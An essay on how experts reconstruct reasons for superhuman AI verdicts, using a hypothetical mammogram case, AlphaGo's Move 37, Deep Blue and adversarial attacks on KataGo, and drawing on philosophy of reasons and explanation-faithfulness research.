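# Human explanations of superhuman AI judgments given after the fact

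## Reasons that produce a judgment and reasons that support it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system outperforms experts at a task and gives no reasons for its verdicts, the experts often supply reasons afterwards. Go professionals did so for Move 37, a surprising move by the program AlphaGo in 2016, and clinicians do so when software flags something on a scan that they had not seen. Such a verdict is a superhuman judgment, meaning that it comes from a system measurably more accurate at the task than the best human experts. A reason that a human supplies for it afterwards is a reconstructed reason. A reconstructed reason can be a good reason for the verdict even if it played no part in producing it. These reasons matter most to the decision subject, the person who is affected by the decision and may be owed reasons for it.

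In a hypothetical case, a radiologist reads a mammogram and sees nothing wrong. An AI system that reads mammograms more accurately than the best radiologists flags the same scan as suspicious, without explanation. The radiologist looks at the image again for longer and notices that the tissue at one spot is a little denser in one breast than in the other. She recommends a biopsy and gives "slight asymmetry" as the reason in her report.

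Ana could ask three questions about her scan: what made the system flag it, what evidence there is that she has cancer, and what the radiologist now believes and why. "Slight asymmetry" seems to answer all three, but it may be right about one and wrong about another. If the system responded to a faint texture across the whole breast, for which radiologists have no name, the phrase is wrong about why the system flagged the scan. It may still be evidence that Ana has cancer, if such asymmetries are more common in women with cancer than in women without it. The phrase is only partly right about the radiologist. She now sees an asymmetry and thinks a biopsy is wise, but she had passed the same image earlier and changed her mind because of the flag.

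### Operative and justifying reasons

Philosophers of action have long distinguished the reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which somebody does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls them normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action. A motivating reason is one that guides the person who acts. The encyclopedia's example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. She has a reason to introduce it because it will reduce child obesity. If she is corrupt, she may instead do it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity still favours the tax, but it is not why she acted. An honest minister might introduce the tax because it will reduce obesity, so one fact can be both a normative and a motivating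 reason. Jonathan Dancy therefore treats the two labels as marking two questions that one can ask about a reason.

Reasons that support a judgment can be called justifying reasons, and reasons that produce it can be called operative reasons. Gibbard notes that "operative reason" is Scanlon's term for a person's reason for doing what she does, however bad that reason is. Someone may take up smoking because it will freak out her parents, and we can report this without granting that it is any reason to smoke.

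A machine that classifies images does not deliberate, so it is awkward to speak of its motives. The encyclopedia also describes reasons that merely explain. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but he sees her infidelity itself as his reason. A machine's operative reasons explain its output in the same way that Othello's belief explains the killing. They are the input features and computations that produced the output. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) apply the philosophers' distinction to algorithms and note that their criticism of current explanation software does not depend on ascribing beliefs or desires to machines.

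Justifying reasons also vary in strength. A fact can favour a biopsy and still be outweighed by facts against it, such as the pain of the procedure and the good chance that the tissue is healthy. So the asymmetry might be real evidence but far too weak to justify the biopsy on its own. The radiologist also left out a justifying reason. The system is right a certain share of the time in cases like Ana's, so the flag itself is evidence of cancer. The radiologist could cite this track-record reason for the biopsy without mentioning any feature of Ana's breast, and it may raise the probability of cancer much more than the asymmetry does.

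### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems make a related distinction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats these definitions and adds that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies that sometimes give conflicting results.

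Either property can occur without the other. If the system responded to the nameless texture, "slight asymmetry" is plausible but unfaithful, because any radiologist would find it believable but it misstates what the system responded to. Suppose an engineer traces the computation and correctly reports that the flag depended on a few hundred tiny differences in brightness, scattered over tissue that looks healthy to every doctor who examines it. That account is faithful but convinces nobody. Neither property makes a reason a good one. The engineer's account could be faithful and reveal that the system had responded to a label in the corner of the image, which is not evidence of cancer.

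Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse the reasons that produce a judgment with the reasons that support it. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to show how the model reasoned. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful "may be the worst-case scenario" here. Unlike gibberish, a persuasive but false explanation gives the judge no warning that she does not know what the prediction is based on.

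They also argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anybody who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People who approve of an explanation are reporting that they find it plausible. If a second radiologist looks at Ana's scan and agrees about the asymmetry, that confirms something about her breast but gives no evidence about how the system reached its judgment.

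An explanation can help people decide better and still be false about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, even though every highlight would be a false report of what the model used.

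Their definition allows for degrees. Any explanation short of the full computation loses information, so almost no explanation is strictly faithful, and they would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. The asymmetry might have contributed a little to the flag on Ana's scan. How much it would have to contribute for the report to count as accurate depends on what the report is for.

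### Reconstruction and rationalization

A reconstructed reason can be true. If the radiologist has formed any view about the machine, that view is a hypothesis, and it might be correct. A reconstruction becomes a rationalization when someone presents it as the reason that produced the judgment and it was not, whether or not that person knows this.

Philosophers tend to use "rationalization" more narrowly. In a blog post, *a theory of rationalization* (2015), Schwitzgebel says that a person rationalizes a belief when the grounds she offers for it are very different from its causes. A reader objected that scientists often accept a theory on a hunch and find the evidence later, and that nobody should call this rationalizing. Schwitzgebel replied that once a person accepts the new evidence as compelling, it becomes one of the causes that sustain her belief. The reply works well for the radiologist's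 own belief that Ana needs a biopsy, because the asymmetry may help sustain that belief once she has noticed it. But it doesn't help defend a claim about why the machine flagged the scan, because the flag was there before anybody mentioned an asymmetry, and a later discovery can't change what produced it.

*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016), a longer treatment, adds the condition that some distorting factor, such as self-interest, makes the person favour the conclusion and then biases her search for support. It offers two tests. Would she have stayed about as confident if the justification had not been available? And would she have found the justification insufficient if she had not already favoured the conclusion? For the radiologist, the answer to both seems to be yes. Without the asymmetry she would still have had the flag, and would probably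 have found something else to write or given up looking. When she had looked at the same tissue without the flag, she had sent Ana home.

But Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat the tests only as symptoms of rationalization, and the radiologist lacks the distorting factor. Her search was tilted by the verdict of a very accurate system, which is excellent evidence. They discuss a similar case, in which a reader expects a study by ice cream manufacturers on the health benefits of ice cream to be flawed, and infers a particular flaw on fairly light evidence. They do not count this as rationalization, because the suspicion is warranted. By the same standard, the radiologist was right to look again and to look harder for trouble. If she went wrong, it was in the report, where she left out the flag that had changed her mind and wrote as if the asymmetry had changed it.

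None of this makes her a liar, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. Rationalization, in the broad sense, depends on what produced the judgment. If she sincerely thinks the system responded to the asymmetry and says so, she may be rationalizing, but she is not lying. If she sees no asymmetry and writes one into the report to satisfy an insurer, she is lying about the scan, whatever the system responded to. Somebody who knows the system responded to something else and tells Ana it was the asymmetry is both lying and rationalizing.

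Some AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, will explain their own answers in fluent prose if a user asks. Whether these explanations accurately reflect how the system reached its answer is a separate dispute from the one about human reconstructions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that they are doubtful because the models have no access to the processes that generate their answers, and because asking for an explanation can itself alter the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a second model could predict a first model's behaviour better after reading its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about how a model decides, but fall well short of a full account. The system in Ana's case doesn't write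 explanations, so the only one available is the radiologist's.

Post hoc explanation methods use software to approximate a model's behaviour after the fact. One of the best known, LIME, builds a simpler model that approximates the original around a single case. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a system refuses a man called Steve a loan. LIME constructs a linear formula that would also refuse him, then reports the weight of his income or his debts in that formula. Another applicant would get different weights, because each formula approximates the system only near one case. For scans, these methods usually produce a heatmap, which highlights the areas of the image that most influenced the output. *Data over dialogue* (2025) objects that such methods only approximate the model and give a doctor who disagrees little reason to change her mind, while *In defence of post-hoc explanations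 in medical AI* (2025) replies that they can give clinicians useful evidence without replicating the system's reasoning. Whichever view is right, someone must still interpret the heatmap to reconstruct a reason. If the radiologist had written "asymmetry" after seeing a red patch over part of Ana's scan, she would have supplied that concept herself, since the software would have shown her only the location.

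### What an expert earns by explaining a verdict

A standard for judging such accounts comes from the reverse case, in which machines explain people's choices. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) considers language models that predict what a person will choose, for instance between two gambles, and then attach a reason such as loss aversion. Wang distinguishes between predicting the choice, giving a coherent rationale for it, and explaining it by tracking whatever actually shaped it. Success at either of the first two is not evidence of the third, because a system that only learned the outcome and then composed a suitable story could also predict and rationalize the choice. Wang would therefore credit a model with explanation only when its account specifies exactly what it is supposed to track and a test distinguishes it from such a story.

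The same argument applies to human experts, and the case for Ana's radiologist is weaker than the case for the language models. The models at least predict the choices they explain, whereas she had called the scan clean and came up with her reason after learning the system's verdict. So far, she deserves credit only for a rationale. One of the checks Wang suggests, swapping the outcome, would show whether she deserves more. We would tell her that the system flagged a scan it had actually passed. If she found a slight asymmetry there too, her findings would be following the flag rather than whatever drives the system.

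Superhuman accuracy makes the problem worse. When a radiologist explains the verdict of an equally good colleague, she can check the explanation against her own judgment. If the asymmetry alone would have led her to order a biopsy, it is at least the sort of reason on which a competent reader acts, and her explanation also serves as a second opinion. She cannot vouch for the superhuman system in this way, because she had the same image, with all her training, and came to the opposite conclusion. She may have overlooked an asymmetry on which she would normally have acted, in which case the system served as a reminder and the reason is fully hers. Or she may see such asymmetries every day and rightly ignore them, and this one seems significant now only because of the flag. Her report would read the same in both cases. The system's advantage may also lie in patterns for which experts have no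 concepts, and then any explanation a radiologist could put into words would be unfaithful, however plausible it sounded.

She may still have been right to change her mind. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the term cognitive deference for cases where a clinician gives more weight to an AI recommendation than to her own assessment. It treats deference as right or wrong depending on how good the recommendation is and what grounds the clinician has for following it. Deferring to a system that outperforms every radiologist is often sensible, even though the system will sometimes be wrong and she may be unable to tell when. But deferring to the system is a different reason from seeing a "slight asymmetry", and the report mentions only the asymmetry.

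One could answer that this does not matter to a patient. Wang describes a pragmatic view on which a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps somebody understand, contest or act on a decision. Wang accepts this view for rationales that serve users, but denies that it earns them scientific credit. Ana wants to know why a doctor proposes to put a needle into her breast; she is not doing science. If the asymmetry is there and is weak evidence of cancer, but the system responded to something else, and the radiologist believes what she wrote, has anyone given Ana a reason?

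## What commentators said about Move 37 and what AlphaGo computed

Move 37 is a real case with a much better record than the invented example of Ana's radiologist, where nobody can check what the system responded to. Experts explained the move in public, some of them during the game, and the company that built AlphaGo later let three professional players study the program's numbers. We can therefore compare what people said about this move with a good part of what AlphaGo computed.

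DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, whom Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) calls the best player of the previous decade. Move 37 came in the second game, on 10 March.

### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board with 19 lines each way. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Players count lines from the nearest edge. Stones on the third line help secure territory along the side, while stones on the fourth line secure less of it but have more influence over the centre.

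A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side towards the centre, to press it down towards the edge. The player who makes it usually gives up territory along the side in return for strength in the middle. Lee had just played a white stone on the fourth line on the right, at Q11, and AlphaGo answered on the fifth line, at P10. This looked far too generous, because White could now take territory one line higher than usual. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, recalls that Go players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. The blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, published during the match, records a similar first impression, that P10 looked like a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side.

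Lee thought for about 15 minutes, then passed up the territory at Q10 and defended at P11, above the black stone. He resigned at move 211.

### How the explanations arrived

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, was explaining the game live on DeepMind's English broadcast. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* reports that he took the move for a transmission error and called P7, which would have supported Black's stones at the lower right, a "more normal move". He is also often credited with saying "I thought it was a mistake", for instance on the web page *Game 2 · Move 37*, which wrongly puts the stone at K10, the centre of the board. But in a press report from the venue, one commentator, a very talented player himself, calls the move very surprising, and the other chuckles and says he thought it was a mistake. The second commentator was probably Chris Garlock, whom Garlock (2016),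 *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, identifies as Redmond's co-host. Redmond was just as baffled, but he doubted that AlphaGo had played the move at all.

DeepMind's own staff did no better. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, was watching in the London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the program well, was narrating the games. In the account that Dharna and colleagues publish, Lanctot recalls that Baker was taken aback, paused, and then tried to work out aloud why the program had chosen the move. The people in the room spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be". Lanctot seems to use "rationalizing" in the everyday sense. They knew they were guessing, so none of them claimed to have found the reason AlphaGo chose the move.

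Fan Hui saw the move's merit much faster. He was the European champion, had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October, and had been advising the team since then. He too found the move odd at first, but by his own account it took him only about ten seconds to see how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. "It's not a human move", he told a reporter, and he kept calling it beautiful. He formed this view before anybody knew who would win, so knowledge of the result couldn't have influenced him. But he had lost to this program repeatedly, which gave him a very good reason to assume that the move made sense and to look for an explanation. Ana's radiologist was in the same position when she looked at the scan for the second time.

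A top professional at first thought the stone at Move 37 was in the wrong place, but within hours players were explaining the move as part of a larger design. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, Kierulf (2016) starts from AlphaGo's odd move at 15, follows it through a supporting stone at 29, and concludes that the program "makes the whole thing work with the creative shoulder hit of 37".

DeepMind published the full human account in September 2016, in commentaries on all five games and on three games AlphaGo had played against itself. Fan wrote them, with analysis by Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, two of China's strongest professionals. They could see the program's estimates of its chances and the continuations it preferred, which no commentator had been able to see in March. The commentaries include both human reasons and the program's numbers, and Fan often distinguishes between them.

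After 26 moves of the fifth game, AlphaGo, playing White, estimated its chance of winning at 56%. In *Challenge Match*, Fan (2016) supports this verdict with an argument he heard over dinner from Nie Weiping, a famous older professional. Nie imagined removing four white stones and four matching black stones from the board. This leaves the overall balance about the same but shows that Black's remaining stones are crowded and inefficient, so the position favours White. Professionals call this kind of comparison tewari, and it is a good reason to prefer White. AlphaGo reached the same verdict without making this comparison, and Fan reports both the estimate and Nie's argument without claiming that the program reasoned as Nie did.

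Fan went further in his comments on move 40 of that game, a surprising jump by AlphaGo. He wrote that the move had surpassed everybody's imagination, "but having seen it, we all agreed it was the right one". He then explained that it loosely linked groups of stones on the left and right and began a web around the centre, and called this the essence of whole-board thinking. A reader can easily mistake this description of the board for a description of what AlphaGo computed.

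### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo searched through possible continuations of the game, guided by two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. The policy network had learned from a large collection of games between people, and it estimated the probability that a human player would make each legal move in a given position. The value network had learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself, and it returned a single number estimating who would win from that position.

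The search itself is called Monte Carlo tree search, and Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, sets out the details. The program builds up a tree of future positions by running one simulation after another. In each simulation it starts from the actual position and steps down the tree. At every step it takes the move with the highest score, where the score is roughly

average result so far + c × policy probability × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

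The first term favours moves that have turned out well in earlier simulations. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates as likely and the search has seldom tried. The constant c controls how much the search explores. DeepMind set it to 5, whereas many earlier Go programs used values below 0.75 or close to zero. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program scores the new position, partly with the value network and partly by playing the game out to the end with a cruder, faster policy. It then uses the score to update the average for every move on the path. AlphaGo searched about 60,000 positions a second this way, then played the move it had visited most often.

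After the match, Silver reported what probability the policy network had given to Move 37. It was one in 10,000. This figure is famous, and it is easy to misread. It was an estimate of how likely a human was to play there, and had nothing to do with the chance that the move would win. It also counted against the move. If neither had been tried yet, a move with a policy probability of one in four would have received a bonus 2,500 times as large. The formula does give unlikely moves a way back, however. Suppose the program has run 10,000 simulations and spent 5,000 of them on the favourite. The favourite's bonus has by then shrunk to about 0.025, while the bonus of a one-in-10,000 move that nobody has tried has grown to 0.05. So sooner or later the search may try the unlikely move, and if the positions that follow score well, it will return to it again and again. (These visit counts are made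 up for illustration. AlphaGo's real ones for this position would be more interesting.)

Fan also learned from DeepMind's data for the second game that AlphaGo's preferred line had contained a different move before Lee played move 36. The program found the shoulder hit at P10 only after White 36 was on the board, so it was not carrying out a plan made twenty moves earlier.

A probably faithful explanation of Move 37 is that AlphaGo's search explored the move despite its low policy probability, and the positions it led to scored better on average than those the alternatives led to. Nobody could learn much about Go from this explanation. It also doesn't explain why the value network scored those positions well, which depends on the network's weights, and no commentator could inspect those. The explanation resembles the engineer's report on Ana's scan, with its hundreds of tiny differences in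 brightness.

### The two accounts side by side

Fan's remark that the move connected with Black's other stones is a claim about the board, which strong players can check and which may well be true. The published data don't show whether the program represented any such connection. Whether stones can connect strongly affects who wins, so a network that learned to predict winners might well have learned to track something similar. Fan's reason is therefore a sensible hypothesis about the program, but his seeing the connection in ten seconds is no evidence that the program represented it. Another professional who saw the same connection would be confirming something about the board, as the second radiologist did about Ana's breast.

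Kierulf's account describes the program less accurately. He is right that the stones played at moves 15, 29 and 37 ended up working together. But if a reader takes him to mean that AlphaGo played the first two to prepare for the shoulder hit, Fan's finding counts against that reading.

Silver says that the move made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board "that ended up winning the game". This is doubtful even as a claim about the game. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* says that the move, P10, "did not win the game" and cites an expert commentary on which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. In analysis by later, stronger programs, the move hardly changed the chances of winning, Lee's answer was fine, and Black had other moves about as good, though most of the programs still rate the move well. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo,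 a free program that plays better than any human, and reported that KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange.

KataGo's agreement is good evidence that the move was sound, but much weaker evidence of why AlphaGo chose it, because the two programs seem to have arrived at it differently. A recent KataGo network gives the move, a shoulder hit, about a quarter of its policy probability before any search, whereas AlphaGo's search had to overcome a very low initial estimate. KataGo learned from games against itself, so its probability, unlike AlphaGo's, is not an estimate of what a person would play. If two programs can play the same move for different reasons, a correct explanation of why the move is good does not necessarily explain why either program played it.

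The commentators' remarks and AlphaGo's computation agree best on how surprising the move was, the point about which commentators had least to say. They were astonished, and the policy network gave the move a probability of one in 10,000. The program's records contain estimates and preferred lines of play, but nothing that reads as a reason why the move was good. KataGo's main developer, himself a strong amateur, doubts that anybody could explain the move in words. He thinks the continuations are easy to see, and the hard part is an overall feeling for which of the resulting positions will be better fifty or a hundred moves later. If he is right, a verbal explanation of Move 37 would mainly satisfy people's curiosity.

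In March 2016, AlphaGo's own estimate showed it with a steady advantage in the last part of the game, while human commentators thought that Lee had been ahead at times. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* asks who, other than AlphaGo, could verify the commentators' opinions. Normally a stronger player corrects a weaker one's commentary, but here the only stronger player was AlphaGo, which could give nothing but numbers.

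### Moves that had no good reason

Move 37 is a fairly easy test of the commentators' method because it was a good move. Anyone who assumed there was a reason for it and searched hard was likely to find something true about the position. Cases where the machine made mistakes are more revealing.

Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March, after he placed a surprising white stone at move 78 and AlphaGo replied badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the program's mistake had come at move 79, but that it "thought" it was doing well and came to a "realisation" only at move 87. He explained, as NPR (2016) reported, that he was referring to the output of the value network, which had been around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. In between, AlphaGo was choosing its moves using a badly mistaken estimate that commentators could not see. *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes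 back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* describes them watching some baffling moves and wondering whether these were mistakes. After Move 37, they could hardly assume that a strange move was an error, since it might be another brilliant one, and they could not tell which until the game had gone on for a while.

Experts also changed their minds about Lee's move 78 in game 4. On the day, Redmond called it "really brilliant" and said that it enabled Lee to win (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4*, 2016). By the next day he had gone through the variations and was convinced that the move did not actually work (Garlock, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, 2016). It had somehow provoked a fatal mistake, which DeepMind's researchers were still trying to understand over breakfast. Redmond's first verdict had relied on the result,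 as verdicts on AlphaGo's moves also did.

In the fifth game, which AlphaGo won, Redmond thought its move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game four. Google's summary says that this early move could also have been "a creative and effective new move". Fan was shocked by a later exchange in the same fight, at move 58, after which a group of AlphaGo's stones died. He checked the data and found that the program's win rate had barely changed. He concluded that AlphaGo was not confused as it had been in game four, and suggested that the profit it made soon afterwards at the bottom of the board may have been the compensation it was looking for. A little later he conceded that it may have missed a chance to finish the game off.

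Fan's inference is weaker than it looks, because the win rate would hold steady after a clever sacrifice and also after a blunder that the program failed to detect. In game four the value network did not detect the mistake, and its output stayed high for several moves afterward. In game five AlphaGo's estimate kept rising, past 70% by move 68 and to 92% by move 144, and AlphaGo won. The charitable reading is therefore probably close to right, but the win rate at move 58 could not have settled the question.

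In the same commentary, Fan checks the experts' prediction against AlphaGo's plan. According to nearly every published commentary, White would have answered a certain black move in the fight with a double hane, a sharp way of bending around the opponent's stones. Fan looked up AlphaGo's planned reply and found a quiet extension. He adds that the program might have chosen differently if the position had come up. Still, strong players had agreed on what AlphaGo would do and why, and they were wrong about its plan. Later researchers have made such checks more systematic by scoring explanations of chess moves and by trying to teach grandmasters concepts extracted from a program.

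In an older case from chess, world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. Late in the first game, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a rook move that nobody could understand. Kasparov won the game. In Nate Silver's account in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov and his team concluded that night that the computer must have seen that the natural move would lose to a checkmate some twenty moves away, which would have required frighteningly deep calculation. Murray Campbell, an engineer who helped build Deep Blue, told Silver that the move came from a bug. The program had been unable to choose a move, so a fail-safe picked one at random.

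How much the rook move affected Kasparov is disputed. He lost the second game and the match, and *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* puts his play against Deep Blue some 200 rating points below his usual form. But he has denied that the move unnerved him, and his public complaints were about moves in the second game, where he suspected that a human had helped the machine. Regardless, if Silver's version is right, some of the world's best chess minds produced a coherent and rather impressive reason for a random move. Like Fan with Move 37, they assumed that a very strong player had a reason and searched the position until they found one. This method nearly always turns up a reason, so finding one is weak evidence that there was any reason behind the machine's move.

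### Groups that were not alive

The examples so far concern single moves. Strong play can also mislead people about what a program understands in general.

In Go, a group of stones is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it surrounds at least two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Players learn this concept as beginners and use it constantly. A commentator might well say that KataGo made a quiet move elsewhere because the group in the corner was already alive. The explanation would usually be true of the board and would usually predict what KataGo did next. It was natural to believe that a program that beat every human could identify which groups were alive.

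In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although it played poorly by ordinary standards and human amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo continued to evaluate the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. People who had seen this strategy could use it themselves. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to beat KataGo without computer help during the games.

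Whatever method KataGo used to judge the safety of its stones, it matched the human concept of life on almost every board that comes up in normal play but differed from it when the stones formed a ring. One conjecture is that the network passes information about safety along a chain of connected stones, and in a closed loop counts the same information more than once. The commentator who explained the quiet move in the corner gave a true reason that fitted thousands of games and justified the move. But it only approximated how KataGo judged the position, and nobody could have found this out by watching KataGo play good opponents in the ordinary way.

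KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, and later work tried more general repairs. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again versions of the ring. Training a program on particular rings doesn't seem to give it the general concept that any club player has.

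KataGo is still far stronger than any human who plays normally against it. Its developer notes that programs of this kind are best at judging small advantages in positions where many moves are nearly equal, and weakest in long forcing sequences, where top professionals still occasionally out-calculate them. Move 37 belongs to the first kind of position, where the program is most reliable and a human reader of the game has the least familiarity.

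### Commentary as teaching

A Go player could object that this is the wrong standard for commentary, which people write to help others play better. In the announcement of his commentary, reported by Garlock, Fan promised that learning from the games would have a "positive, enlightening impact on one's Go strength and style". If a student learns from him that a stone on the fifth line can sometimes link up a whole side of the board, it doesn't matter to the student whether AlphaGo represented the link.

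There is fairly good evidence that players did learn from AlphaGo. Fan's world ranking rose from 633rd into the 300s during the months he played against the program. DeepMind (2017) quotes Zhou Ruiyang, who worked with Fan on the commentaries, saying that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". Silver says that the shoulder hit is now part of Go knowledge, and that professionals study the corner openings that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, came to prefer over traditional ones. Lanctot cites Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that human players have made better decisions since superhuman programs appeared.

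It is less clear that explanations are responsible for this. KataGo's developer thinks new openings have mattered less than one might suppose, because their small advantages disappear among the larger mistakes people make later in the game. He thinks players benefit most from the quick, reliable feedback they can now get on every move. Professionals who feel comfortable with a move like 37 today mostly developed that feeling by practising with programs, and they could not put much of it into words. Noam Brown, who led the work on the poker program Libratus, says in Dharna and colleagues that poker professionals also all train with bots now. He says they adopted Libratus's practice of betting far more than the pot, which good players had avoided because they associated it with bad players.

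Some players don't need a reconstructed reason to follow the programs. One longtime amateur says that players at his level dropped certain old corner sequences because they had heard that the programs rate them as bad, and that they lack the skill to understand why. He is openly describing trust based only on the programs' track record.

A reconstruction can be useful in practice, as it was for Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy. He watched a program called Diplodocus abandon its home territory under attack and push into regions that were easier to defend. He drew from this the principle of heading for certain safe areas early, and he reports that it helped him keep pace with the program for a long time in one tournament. He declined to copy its full opening as Germany because it felt too risky, though he suspects he would do better on average with it. The principle could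 be useful to him whether or not Diplodocus had any notion of a safe area, because he tried it in his own games and could drop it if it failed.

The objection is right about commentary of this kind, but Fan also makes claims about the program itself, telling readers what AlphaGo believed, what it planned and what it may have been looking for. He took some of these claims directly from the data and inferred others from the board. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, the same commentators trace a strange white move at 20, which Fan assures the reader is "no misprint", to the program's experience of many games against itself. They still look for the reasoning behind it. This is harmless for a student, who wants to know what to do on the next board and will soon find out if the advice is bad. But someone who wants to know how far to trust the program on an unfamiliar board needs the claims about it to be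 true. Before 2023, that person could have read many excellent commentaries on KataGo's games without learning that it might misjudge a ring of stones.

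## How clinicians explain AI findings they did not make

A radiologist reading a scan that an AI has flagged is in much the same position as someone who has to rely on KataGo on an unfamiliar board. Each patient is a new case, and she wants to know how far to trust this particular verdict. She has less to work with than the Go commentators, who could look up AlphaGo's estimates and see the result of the game within hours. She usually gets a mark on an image, and may not learn for years whether it was right.

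### From the alert to the record

After reading Ana's mammogram on her own, the radiologist clicks a button to show the AI's findings, and a shape appears over one spot in the left breast. She zooms in on it, adjusts the contrast, and compares it with the right breast and with last year's images. On the first reading she had a few minutes for the whole examination, and now she spends a minute on one square centimetre. A trained person looking this closely will find some difference between almost any patch of breast tissue and its mirror image. She finds an asymmetry and records it because a radiology report is supposed to describe what is in the image.

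The flag also changes how much the asymmetry matters. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 0.6% of women at screening have cancer, that 10% of the women the system flags have it, and that this kind of asymmetry is twice as common in women with cancer as in women without. Before the flag, the asymmetry would raise Ana's probability of cancer from 0.6% to about 1.2%, and the radiologist would rightly ignore it. After the flag, it raises the probability from 10% to about 18%.

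But the second calculation is correct only if the asymmetry is new information. If the system had already responded to the asymmetry, the 10% partly reflects it, and the radiologist is counting the same evidence twice. So the asymmetry adds most to the case for a biopsy when the system responded to something else, which is also when her report is most misleading about what caused the flag.

The second look can turn out in three ways. First, the clinician may find a real sign that she had missed, such as a small mass with ragged edges, and can report it as her own finding. The system probably responded to the same sign, though she can't be sure.

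She may find something ambiguous, like the asymmetry, that she would normally have passed over. If she finds nothing, she has to dismiss the flag, recommend a biopsy and admit that the flag is her only reason, or write something too vague to check. The ambiguous sign is the most likely source of a rationalization, because she can honestly report seeing it even though it was too weak to have changed her mind.

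### What radiologists did with marks they could not explain

The best direct observation of how clinicians explain AI findings comes from Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. They spent ten months and more than 500 hours in a large US teaching hospital, watching 40 radiologists in three departments make over 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had an AI tool that gave results without explanation. The radiologists had to form their own view before they looked at the tool's result, and in all three departments their view differed from the result more often than not.

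The tools were about as accurate as radiologists, so their results were not superhuman judgments, and a radiologist who overruled a tool was not overruling a more accurate system.

Radiologists in the chest department took the tool's marks seriously. They were looking for lung nodules, small round growths that may be cancer, on CT scans made up of hundreds of thin slices through the body. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and pulled up older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call these "AI interrogation practices". One radiologist examined three marks he had not expected, accepted two and rejected one. Another said the tool occasionally picks up something real that she had looked at and ignored.

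The radiologists' "interrogation" consisted of examining the lungs, since they could not question the tool. One of them looked at two unexpected marks and said that the tool had picked up normal parts of bone, which can look like nodules. He rejected the tool's verdict but still reconstructed a reason for it. His account of the mistake is plausible, and he arrived at it the same way Fan arrived at his account of Move 37, by asking what in front of him could have prompted the AI's choice.

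The breast radiologists mostly ignored their tool. They saw over 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes for each. The tool marked far more spots than they did, including scars and harmless calcium deposits that had been stable for years. They glanced at the marks and moved on, or "blew them off", as one put it. Another complained that the tool had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical to her. They also gave little weight to the absence of a mark, and would go ahead with a biopsy of a worrying spot even if the tool had not marked it.

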